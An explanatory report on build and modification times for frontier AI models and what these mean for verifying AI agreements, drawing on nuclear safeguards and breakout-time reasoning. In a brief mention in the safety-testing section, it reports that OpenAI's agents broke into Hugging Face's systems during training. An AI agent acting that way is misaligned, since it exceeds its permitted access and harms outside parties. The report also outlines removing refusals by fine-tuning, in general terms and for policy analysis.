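# How long it takes to build or modify a frontier AI model, and what this means for verification

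## How a frontier model is made, changed and used

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Current frontier models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it piece by piece. This lets them answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. Building a new one takes months and many specialized chips. Someone who already has a model can often change what it does, or use it for harm, in hours or days on a few machines. This difference matters to any government that wants to limit what others do with AI, because a limit is largely ineffective if violators can finish before anyone notices and reacts.

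The leading companies disclose little about how they train their models, so the stages are easier to follow in a model somewhat behind theirs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a family of six such models, which the team published with the data and code. The flagship, the largest of the six, beats some versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a few tests of tool use but lags on expert-level science.

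### From chips to a released model

To train a model, a developer first needs hardware that can do an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because they do a great many at once. The K2 Team used servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, connected by a fast network so that many servers could work on one model. A developer does not have to run the data center itself. The company Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, in a cluster that another company, Prime Intellect, managed, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

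Chips of different generations run at different speeds, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format common in training, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 2.25 × 10¹⁵ for one version of the B300, or about 2.3 H100-equivalents, which would put Arcee's cluster at roughly 4,700. The conversion is crude because it counts only peak speed. Nvidia's H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 and so counts as one unit, but its slower memory and network connections mean it gets less done.

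Before pretraining, the first and usually longest training run, a model is a fixed pattern of calculations filled with arbitrary numbers called weights. Training consists of changing these weights. The training software feeds in a stretch of text and has the model predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). It then compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The K2 Team trained its model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, much of it machine-generated.

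The size of such a run is the total number of operations, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip). A common rule of thumb, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* also applies, is six FLOP per token for every weight in use. The K2 flagship has 379 billion weights but uses only about 23.6 billion of them for each token. Pretraining it on 15.1 trillion tokens therefore takes a little over 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion). Chips run well below their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Beam's developers got 21% of peak speed in steady pretraining, while *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 41% for a 32-billion-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI. At those rates a single H100 would need roughly 170 to 330 years to pretrain the K2 flagship, which is why developers use clusters of chips.

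The K2 Team then continued the same training on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen and often much longer documents. Developers call this mid-training, and it is best counted as the last part of pretraining, as Ettinger and colleagues do for Olmo 3.

Post-training then turns a model that can continue any text into one that can complete tasks. The K2 Team made five specialist versions of the flagship by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a web search or a scientific problem, a program scores the outcome, and training favors whatever worked. The team merged the five sets of weights into one, which took minutes. Tests of the merged model exposed gaps, such as poor performance with an unfamiliar harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The team then did a last round of fine-tuning, which is further training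 on a smaller set of examples, to address those gaps. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek instead combined its specialists by distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others.

After safety tests, the developer releases the model in one of two forms. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can't take them back. Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek estimated that its open-weight model V4, which has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, was about three to six months behind them in reasoning.

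Running a finished model is called inference. It takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training, because the weights don't have to be corrected afterwards, and it needs far less equipment. At two bytes per weight, the K2 flagship's weights take up 758 gigabytes, so the whole model fits on one of the team's eight-chip servers, which has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory.

### Why the later stages are cheap

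*EngGPT2* (2026) breaks down the chip time used to train a much smaller model. Of about 250,000 chip-hours, pretraining took about 235,000 and post-training took 4,000. Post-training's share of total FLOP was even smaller, at less than 1%, because the chips ran at well below a tenth of their peak speed during it. Monitoring FLOP alone therefore makes post-training look smaller than monitoring chip time does. The proportions also vary between developers. For Olmo 3, post-training took about 9 of 56 days, partly because the team ran each stage several times to find good settings.

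Pretraining costs so much because it has to teach the model nearly everything. The K2 Team credits it with most of the flagship's knowledge and its general command of language. Ettinger and colleagues describe their pretrained model as a foundation from which post-training can easily elicit skills such as tool use. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples only has to change how the model uses what it has already learned, such as English or chemistry.

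Even the pretraining figure leaves out much of the cost of developing a new model. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on computing in 2024. Over slightly later periods, the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, generated data and unreleased models. A compan​y that learns from the leaders what works might avoid much of this spending, but Denain and Wu find only weak support for this in their data, which cover three companies and have wide error bars.

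Someone who obtains a copy of the finished weights skips all of it, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. Downloading the K2 flagship's 758 gigabytes takes about ten minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or an hour or two over a good household connection.

### Four acts

"Developing dangerous AI" covers at least four activities, which differ in what a person must have before starting, though public debate tends to treat them as one.

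The first is building a new model, which means starting from arbitrary numbers and going through pretraining, as the K2 Team did.

Adding capability to an existing model is a smaller job than building a new one. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, the Allen Institute's team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, producing a stronger model, Olmo 3.1 Think. The extra training used about 113,000 chip-hours, or 8% of the chip time the team had set aside for the original. When a model's weights are open, other people can train it further too. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training that adjusts every weight of the DeepSeek-V4 models on a cluster of Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei. A better harness can also add capability without any training.

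Redirecting a model to a forbidden use means changing which requests it complies with. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help breaking into computer networks. A criminal group downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model on examples in which it complies. The model no longer refuses these requests, though it may have learned nothing new about networks.

The last act is using a model without changing it. For example, a government that has promised not to use AI to identify dissidents could break that promise by running an existing model on intercepted messages, which would leave the model's weights unchanged.

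There is no sharp line between building a model and adding capability to one. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 35,000 chip-hours of continued pretraining, which is pretraining resumed on existing weights, followed by about 17,000 of fine-tuning. Whether the result counts as a new model or an improved one depends on who is asking and why. Distillation also blurs the distinction, because a developer can train a model from scratch and still draw capability from a competitor's model. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling its model Claude, using more than 13 million exchanges taken from it.

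### What it means to verify a rule

Verification means establishing whether someone else keeps a rule. For agreements between states, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines it as any process by which members can assess each other's compliance. It calls the party being examined the Prover and the party examining it the Verifier. A Verifier can work alone, using satellite images and intelligence, or with the Prover's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is more specific, requiring the means to detect a violation reliably and before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

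National regulators and outside evaluators could also act as verifiers, alongside states. A regulator may want to know whether exported chips are where the buyer declared them to be, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a method that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. Outside evaluators could examine the models themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that laboratories publish, for each new generation, how long the system took to build and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose scope the team had set beforehand.

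A verifier has to look for different things depending on whether a model is being made, changed or used. Building a new model takes thousands of chips, a place to house them and the power to run them, and these are hard to hide. Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods, all aimed at detecting unauthorized data centers or training runs. They include satellite imagery, customs records, inspections and chips that report their own location.

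A developer can add capability to a model inside a known data center that also does lawful work, so the verifier has to learn what the chips computed as well as where they are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves the site. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. This kind of checking is not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computation today, but could after five years of serious effort.

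A redirected model may leave no trace beyond a handful of machines. Verifiers would have to learn who holds copies of the weights, test how a suspect copy behaves, or hear from someone involved. If people misuse a model without altering it, even testing the weights won't reveal the misuse. A forbidden use differs from a permitted one only in the requests, the answers and what people do with those answers. A company that serves a closed model from its own machines can record the requests and answers, but when users run downloaded weights, only they have the records. Harack and colleagues are most pessimistic about a rule of this kind, on AI-enabled weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited even after those five years.

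*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that its mechanisms detect violations, but that investigation and enforcement must follow to stop them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and leaves the response open. Detection and response must together fit within the breakout time, the period between the start of a violation and the moment the violator has the forbidden capability. This period may change over the life of an agreement. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that during a pause in frontier development, growth in computing power would let a secret project reach the frozen frontier ever sooner. For which of the four acts can others detect a violation and respond before it succeeds?

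## Breakout time and timely detection in nuclear safeguards and in AI

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same question for about fifty years, and they start with how long a violator would need to make a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in countries that have promised not to make nuclear weapons. Most of these sites have a lawful purpose, such as generating electricity, but some of their material could also be used in a bomb. Inspectors therefore have to notice missing material while there is still time to respond.

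### How inspectors set their timetable

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on how far enrichment has raised the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, where that share is at least 20%, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

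Conversion time is how long it takes to turn a given form of nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. In estimating it, the IAEA assumes that the violator already has every plant the work requires, has tested the processes on substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate leaves out the time to move the material to the plant and to assemble the bomb.

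| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides and other compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside fuel that has been in a reactor | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Less enriched uranium, natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals in the last column come from the glossary's 2001 edition, in which the IAEA wrote that the time to detect a diversion should roughly match the conversion time. These goals determine how often inspectors visit. Separated plutonium needs a check every month because it is nearly ready for use. Fresh fuel for a power station needs only a yearly check, since a violator would still have to enrich it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that inspections still typically take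 place every one, three or twelve months, with some randomly timed visits in between.

Every detection goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time estimated for that material, so a state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the bomb's metal parts about three weeks before the next one. The goals also allow no time for other governments to react. Baker cites critics who add that enrichment is much faster now than when the IAEA set the goals, and that a bomb may need only an eighth to a half of a significant quantity. The IAEA relies partly on deterrence, since a state can't count on going unnoticed until the next inspection.

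The IAEA accepts longer intervals in a country where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities, because a violator there would probably have to build a conversion plant first. The time available therefore depends on the violator's facilities as well as its material.

Timeliness goals address abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once. A state may instead take a little at a time over a year or so. Inspectors look for this by checking whether the material accounts balance over the whole period.

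### The Iran deal's one-year standard

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran signed with six other countries and the European Union in 2015, applied similar reasoning to a whole country. Its negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which in nuclear policy usually means the time a country needs to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. The American negotiators had instructions to raise it from weeks to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts the starting point at two to three months.

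JINSA (2022), an American advocacy group critical of the deal, lists four factors that determine breakout time. The size and enrichment level of the uranium stockpile determine how much work is left, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) determine how fast it goes. Breakout time is roughly the remaining work divided by that speed.

The enrichment level matters more than one might expect, because enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach the 90% used in weapons. Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran held about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for a bomb after further enrichment, and was running more than 10,000 centrifuges.

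The 2015 deal changed all four factors. For 15 years, Iran could enrich only to 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of gas enriched to that level. For ten years, it could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest and least capable type. It also could not accumulate uranium enriched in advanced centrifuges during those ten years, as the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021) explains. Together these limits produced the breakout estimate of about 12 months. As Defense One points out, negotiators could have allowed a larger stockpile in exchange for fewer centrifuges.

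The estimate was narrower than public debate often suggested. *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under Iran Deal*, from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, tied it to Iran's declared facilities. Using only secret sites would have taken much longer, according to Defense One, though inspectors would have been less likely to detect it. The estimate also covered only the time needed to produce the material. Former American officials have said that turning the material into a weapon could take about another year, which would leave more time to intervene, though Iran could hide that work more easily.

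A long breakout time was useful only if others could act within it. JINSA judged that anything under two months could strain the ability of the United States and its partners to detect a dash for a bomb and respond effectively. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits step by step, and by June 2020 estimates of its breakout time ranged from three to six months. The range was wide partly because outsiders had little data on the advanced centrifuges, whereas a decade of IAEA reports covered the old ones. Breakout time measures what a country could do, which may differ from what it intends. Iran announced its steps past the limits to the IAEA beforehand, and the Arms Control Association saw no sign that it had decided to build a bomb.

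### What the record of nuclear verification shows

Baker reviewed agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements between Washington and Moscow to limit their arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system in each group has had no known major failure. For example, the sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

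Earlier systems did worse, above all the IAEA's standard inspection agreements from the 1970s onward, which were designed to verify what happened at declared sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under such agreements, and the inspections did not reveal them. Iraq came close to building a bomb, and did some of the work in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Other governments learned how close only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991.

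Experts whom Baker cites say the original negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret sites. According to these experts, the negotiators also thought that most states would find it too hard to build a complete fuel cycle alone, and that governments would not accept inspectors with wide access. After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which states declare more and inspectors may visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. The IAEA still depends on tips from intelligence agencies to learn where to look.

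The stronger systems have a good record, but they have rarely been tested. Baker calls the Additional Protocol nearly untested against secret weapons work, because only Iran is known to have pursued a weapons program while under one. The IAEA found traces of undeclared activity there, but it isn't clear how long after the activity took place. This matters for arguments about timing, because the record mostly shows whether inspectors found a violation and seldom how fast they found it. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material or activity in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

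North Korea shows that detecting a violation does not always stop the violator. Early inspections found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Despite years of diplomacy, it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the treaty sets no penalties, and governments decide what to do next.

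### The condition for timely detection

Applying this reasoning to AI requires separating the violator's work from the monitors' work. Build time runs from the decision to make a new frontier model until the model works, and any estimate of it must state the assets the developer starts with. Modification time runs from when someone first holds or has access to an existing model until the model has the changed behavior or added capability.

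Breakout time ends when the violator has the forbidden capability, so its length depends on the fastest route open to the violator. For example, if a rule forbids models that can break into well-defended networks, a developer with no model needs enough time to build one, while a developer with a copy of a nearly capable model needs only enough time to modify it.

Breakout time starts when someone first breaks the rule, which may be long after they decide to break it. A company could lawfully buy chips, collect data and rehearse on small models, and commit its first violation only when it starts the forbidden training run. Its breakout time would then be the length of that run plus any training that follows. This resembles the IAEA's assumption that a violator has prepared everything in advance. If the rule also forbids undeclared clusters of chips, breakout time starts earlier and monitors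 have more time.

Detection delay runs from the start of the violation until another party has convincing evidence of it. Response delay runs from that evidence until a response takes effect. Detection is timely if

detection delay + response delay < breakout time.

The response window is breakout time minus response delay, and detection is useful only if it comes within that window. Gan does the same subtraction for a country trying to catch up with a paused rival. If breakout takes 12 months and the response takes five, for example, monitors have seven months to find convincing evidence. If the violator needs two days and the response takes two weeks, the window is negative and even instant detection comes too late. The rule must then slow the violation, speed up the response, or rely on something other than catching violators in time.

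How much evidence counts as "convincing" is a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. According to an article in War on the Rocks, each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. A government that insists on near-certainty will wait longer for evidence, so detection takes longer even with the same sensors. Acting on weak evidence leads to more accusations against innocent parties. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives figures for both risks in its material accounting, with a 90% chance of detection where the agency wants high assurance and usually no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

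All three terms are estimates, so it is safer to compare the shortest plausible breakout time with the longest plausible delays. In the example above, detection after five months leaves a margin of two months, but if the true breakout time is eight months, the response arrives two months late.

### Where the analogy with nuclear material is weak

The analogy is closest for chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that advanced chips and nuclear material both have civilian and military uses, are expensive, can be counted, and come from a few suppliers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports that researchers have come to favor controls on chips over monitoring capabilities because nuclear verification methods fit software badly. Baker is optimistic about verifying AI training only when it uses thousands of specialized chips, and only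 if inspectors can examine those chips without exposing their owners' secrets.

The condition changes for model weights because people can copy them. Inspectors can detect diverted uranium by finding a shortfall, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so no inventory shows a loss. Copying hampers the response even more. Under the 2013 interim deal, Iran diluted or converted its 20% enriched uranium, and its breakout time rose. A government can't do the same with weights once unknown people hold copies, because any copies it misses will still work. It can punish the thief or defend against the model's use, but it can't take the capability back. So if a model already has the forbidden capability, detection and response must both happen before a copy leaves the building, and the transfer may take only minutes or hours. The condition still applies unchanged to building new models,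 because chips can't be copied this way.

AI also differs from uranium in that a better model can help researchers build a still better one, whereas enriched uranium does not help enrich more. In Gan's illustrative scenario, better models and growing computing power together let a developer cover the first half of a stretch of AI progress in about 15 months and the second half in about three. These numbers come from the scenario's assumptions, not from measurements, but they show how assuming a steady rate could mislead monitors. Monitors who found a violator at the halfway point might expect to have another 15 months when they had only about three.

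The same condition applies to AI, but breakout time is harder to estimate. It depends on how far the permitted models are from the forbidden level and how much they help with research, so the parties would have to recalculate it as these change. For this reason, some proposals for an AI pause would set the permitted level based on breakout time.

The Iran deal covered a country that had no bomb and whose declared centrifuges inspectors could count. An AI agreement would begin with large stocks of chips spread among many owners and no agreed inventory. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that if monitors can't find hidden facilities, they monitor only the computing power that its owners choose to show, which was the IAEA's position before the 1990s. Inspectors may also have fewer clues than in nuclear work. Centrifuges scatter distinctive uranium particles that inspectors can sample, and Baker sees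 no obvious counterpart for AI. Unknown chips make the true breakout time shorter than the estimate by an unknown amount, but they don't change the condition for timely detection.

Existing models can undermine a rule more than existing chips can. If anyone can already download a model with the forbidden capability, the breakout time for that capability is close to zero. If such a model has the capability but refuses to use it, the breakout time is the time it takes to remove the refusal. In both cases, a rule that depends on timely detection still requires inspectors to detect a violation within the breakout time, and they probably can't.

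The lack of an agreed measure of AI capability is a more basic problem, because it can leave breakout time without an end point. A critic who thinks the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg of plutonium is too high can redo the estimate with a lower figure. There is no similar unit for the ability to design a biological weapon or automate AI research. Two governments could test the same model and disagree about whether the violator already has the forbidden capability. Until they agree on a test, they can't say whether detection would be timely, however good their data.

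The parties could instead agree on something countable. The War on the Rocks article considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Breakout time would then have a clear end, when an undeclared run passes the limit. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a run could stay below the limit and still produce the kind of model the parties were worried about. The limit also does little about fine-tuning, because training an existing model to comply with forbidden requests might use far less computation than the limit.

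## How long it takes to build a new frontier model

Building a new model is the slowest of the four acts, and the time it takes depends on what the developer already has. A laboratory with a large cluster and a tested method can probably do it in three to eight months. A developer that also has to build a data center will usually need more than a year.

| Starting point | Work that remains | Rough build time |
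|---|---|---|
| A working laboratory with chips and a tested method | Pretraining, post-training, testing | 3–8 months |
| A data center but no model program | The same, plus hiring, data and experiments | 10–18 months |
| No data center | The same, plus chips, a building and power | 15–30 months, or about a year at the fastest |

These ranges come from adding up separate stages, because leading companies rarely publish a full schedule for a model. The last row assumes that the developer runs its experiments on rented chips during construction, which can save most of a year.

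### Chips, a building and power

Renting is the fastest way to get chips. Cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds or low thousands of them for weeks or months, often at a few days' notice, according to *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing used for AI. A thousand H100s rented for two months can do roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than the K2 flagship's pretraining took.

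Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Meta, for example, waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. A developer that wants hundreds of thousands often needs a new data center as well, which typically takes one to two years, or two to three if the site needs a very large power plant. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait, though it says the effect could be smaller.

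The fastest well-documented construction project is xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared at a former Electrolux building. By September 2, 131 days later, the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's article on lead times gives 122 days and puts the usual time for a project of that size at about two years. xAI saved time by fitting out an existing building.

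xAI's next site took longer but was much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, workers began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025, and the first cluster was running by October. To get power quickly, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. By June 2026 the site had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

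Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* follows a more conventional project, a campus of eight buildings in Texas. Land clearing began in May 2024, and the first building was fully running 16 months later. Oracle, which owns the chips, had begun delivering them three months before that, while construction was still under way. Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings by September 2026, and Epoch AI expected the last two in about November, 29 months after land clearing began.

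| Site | What was there before | Time to first large cluster | Size of that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | An empty factory building | Just over 4 months | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Colossus 2 | Land beside an existing building | Under 8 months | 278,000 H100-equivalents |
| Stargate Abilene | Uncleared land | 16 months | 127,000 H100-equivalents |

Published ranges can look much longer than this. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over one year to about 3.6 years, but many of those sites are meant to draw a gigawatt or more. A violator can start training as soon as the first cluster works, before the campus is finished, so monitors should use the shorter figure.

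All these dates are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after it gets its roof. The estimates can be off by months, even for a closely watched site. In April 2026, Epoch AI moved its date for the third and fourth Abilene buildings from April 1 to late May, and its date for the last two from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

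The dates also leave out the time between the decision to build and the first visible work on the ground. Finding a site, getting permits and arranging power can add months or fail altogether. In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission shelved Amazon's data center proposal because of unanswered questions.

A developer can avoid the wait for construction by taking over a cluster someone else has built. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, which by then had more than 220,000 chips. According to the announcement, Anthropic would get access within the month. Monitors who watch only for construction would miss such a change of user, because the building would look the same from above.

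### Experiments

Before committing a large cluster to one long run, a developer tests designs, data and training settings on smaller models. Denain and Wu's figures show that such work outside the final runs accounts for most of a company's spending on research computing, but they don't show how many months it takes.

The best recent evidence comes from Meta. In June 2025 it announced a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, meant to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. When it announced the model, Meta wrote that it had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods, including model architecture and data selection. The laboratory's head said that the infrastructure was also new (quoted in The Next Web, 2026).

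Meta therefore took about ten months, including training. It already had data centers, plenty of money and years of experience with its earlier Llama models, so ten months is a sensible lower figure for a developer with chips but no working program. The upper figure of 18 months allows about nine months for experiments before a long training run begins. An inexperienced team might take more than 18 months, but any team that can copy a published method might need much less time.

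Experiments can overlap with construction because they need far fewer chips than the final run. They can also overlap with pretraining. While the new model is still learning to predict text, a team can prepare post-training data and test reinforcement learning tasks on an older model.

### The training run

Once the chips and the method are ready, the length of the run follows from four numbers:

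training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilization).

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025 was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, at 40% utilization, a run of that size takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days.

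Utilization is the hardest of these numbers for an outsider to know, and it greatly affects how long a run takes. Denain and Wu use a range of about 15% to 35% for pretraining at two Chinese companies. The same run would take 167 days at 35% utilization and 390 days at 15%. The formula also assumes that the run never stops. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites a logbook showing that when Meta trained its OPT model, hardware failures prevented the run from continuing for more than a day or two at a time.

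Newer chips shorten the run. Epoch AI counts a Blackwell chip of the kind installed at Abilene as about 2.5 H100s, so 100,000 of them could finish the same run in about 58 days. All of Colossus 2 could in theory do it in 13 days. In practice, adding chips brings diminishing returns, because they have to exchange results constantly and only so many can work usefully on one model. Developers have also tended to use extra computing power to train larger models, so actual runs have not become shorter.

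As of October 2026, there seems to be no published estimate of total FLOP for any closed model released that year. The reports listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* include none. OpenAI has disclosed one of the four numbers, the chip count, for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, its largest run so far. If those were Blackwell chips at 40% utilization, two months of training would come to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and six months to about 1.6 × 10²⁷.

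Construction dates roughly limit how long that run could have lasted. If the site was Abilene, it didn't have about 100,000 chips until its second building was running, which Epoch AI dates to late December 2025. OpenAI released Astra a little over eight months later. The run could have started earlier on fewer chips, but it can't have used about 100,000 for longer than that, and post-training and testing must have taken some of that time.

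### Post-training and testing

Post-training uses few chips but can take a substantial part of the schedule. *EngGPT2*, which describes a model far below the frontier, reports 23 days of pretraining, seven of mid-training, less than one of training on long documents and about ten of post-training. Post-training took about a quarter of the total time, though it ran on at most 64 chips, compared with up to 512 for pretraining. For Olmo 3, post-training took about a sixth of the total time.

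No leading company has published a comparable figure for a recent model. If the same proportions hold at the frontier, a pretraining run of two to five months would need another two to seven weeks of post-training. They may not hold, because leading companies now do much more reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, since the model spends most of its time producing attempts at a task. The range of three to eight months for a working laboratory allows for somewhat longer post-training.

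Safety testing adds time for developers that do it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would slow Astra's development and add testing until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model 27 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems.

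A violator would probably skip most of this work. It would need to test whether the model can do what the violator wants, which may take a few days, but it has no reason to wait for approval or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Estimates of a violator's breakout time should therefore exclude the time a lawful company spends on safety.

### How long a run is worth making

Epoch AI found that training time for frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, based on 38 large language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest of their time. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worth making, and that on current trends developers would reach this limit around May 2027. That date is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

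The limit follows from the speed of progress. A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start now with today's chips and algorithms, or wait and start with better ones. Waiting leaves less time to train. To find the best compromise, let *g* be the yearly growth rate of effective compute, meaning the computing a fixed budget buys per month of training, adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. A run that starts at time *S* and must end at time *T* then achieves a total proportional to

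e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*).

The first factor rises with waiting, and the second falls. Setting the derivative with respect to *S* to zero gives *g*(*T* − *S*) = 1, so the best run length is *T* − *S* = 1/*g*.

Epoch AI estimates that each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three, and chips give 1.35 times as much computing for the same money. The combined growth rate, *g*, is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, so 1/*g* is about 8.6 months. Waiting one month to start makes the training about 12% more productive, but it also uses up about 12% of the time available for an 8.6-month run, so a developer gains nothing by waiting longer or starting sooner.

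The limit on the length of a training run depends heavily on which kinds of progress are counted. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues calculated a limit of 3.6 years when they counted only better hardware, and 6.5 months when they also counted better algorithms and growing budgets. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer keeps installing newer chips during the run but can't change the algorithm, which gave a limit of about ten months. Epoch AI's current estimate is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

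Effective compute falls only gradually when a run exceeds the limit. By the formula above, a run twice the best length still achieves 74% of the maximum effective compute by the same date. A company in a close race may care about losing a quarter of its effective compute, but a 17-month run would still produce a strong model.

### Do developers behave this way?

A student project from 2023, *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, compared the theory with data on past runs. The theory assumes that developers buy the most cost-effective chips available when they start, but the average run used a chip released about two and a half years earlier. This roughly halved the computing developers got for their money. In the largest runs, the chips were about three years old. The project also found no sign that developers gave up training time to get better hardware.

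There are good reasons for this. New generations of chips arrive every one to two years, so a developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets the same chips anyway. It can also keep using its chips after the run ends, so it doesn't have to recover their whole cost from one model. Researchers connected with the open-source group EleutherAI said they didn't plan their runs around expected progress because it was too hard to predict.

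The project still found nothing that contradicted most of the limits. The longest of the 95 runs in its data lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest limit, 5.4 months at the time. Its crude estimate, based only on this data, was that runs before 2030 would seldom last more than about six months. Sevilla and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They argued that developers don't need to calculate the best length, because those that happen to train for much longer or shorter will fall behind those that come close to it.

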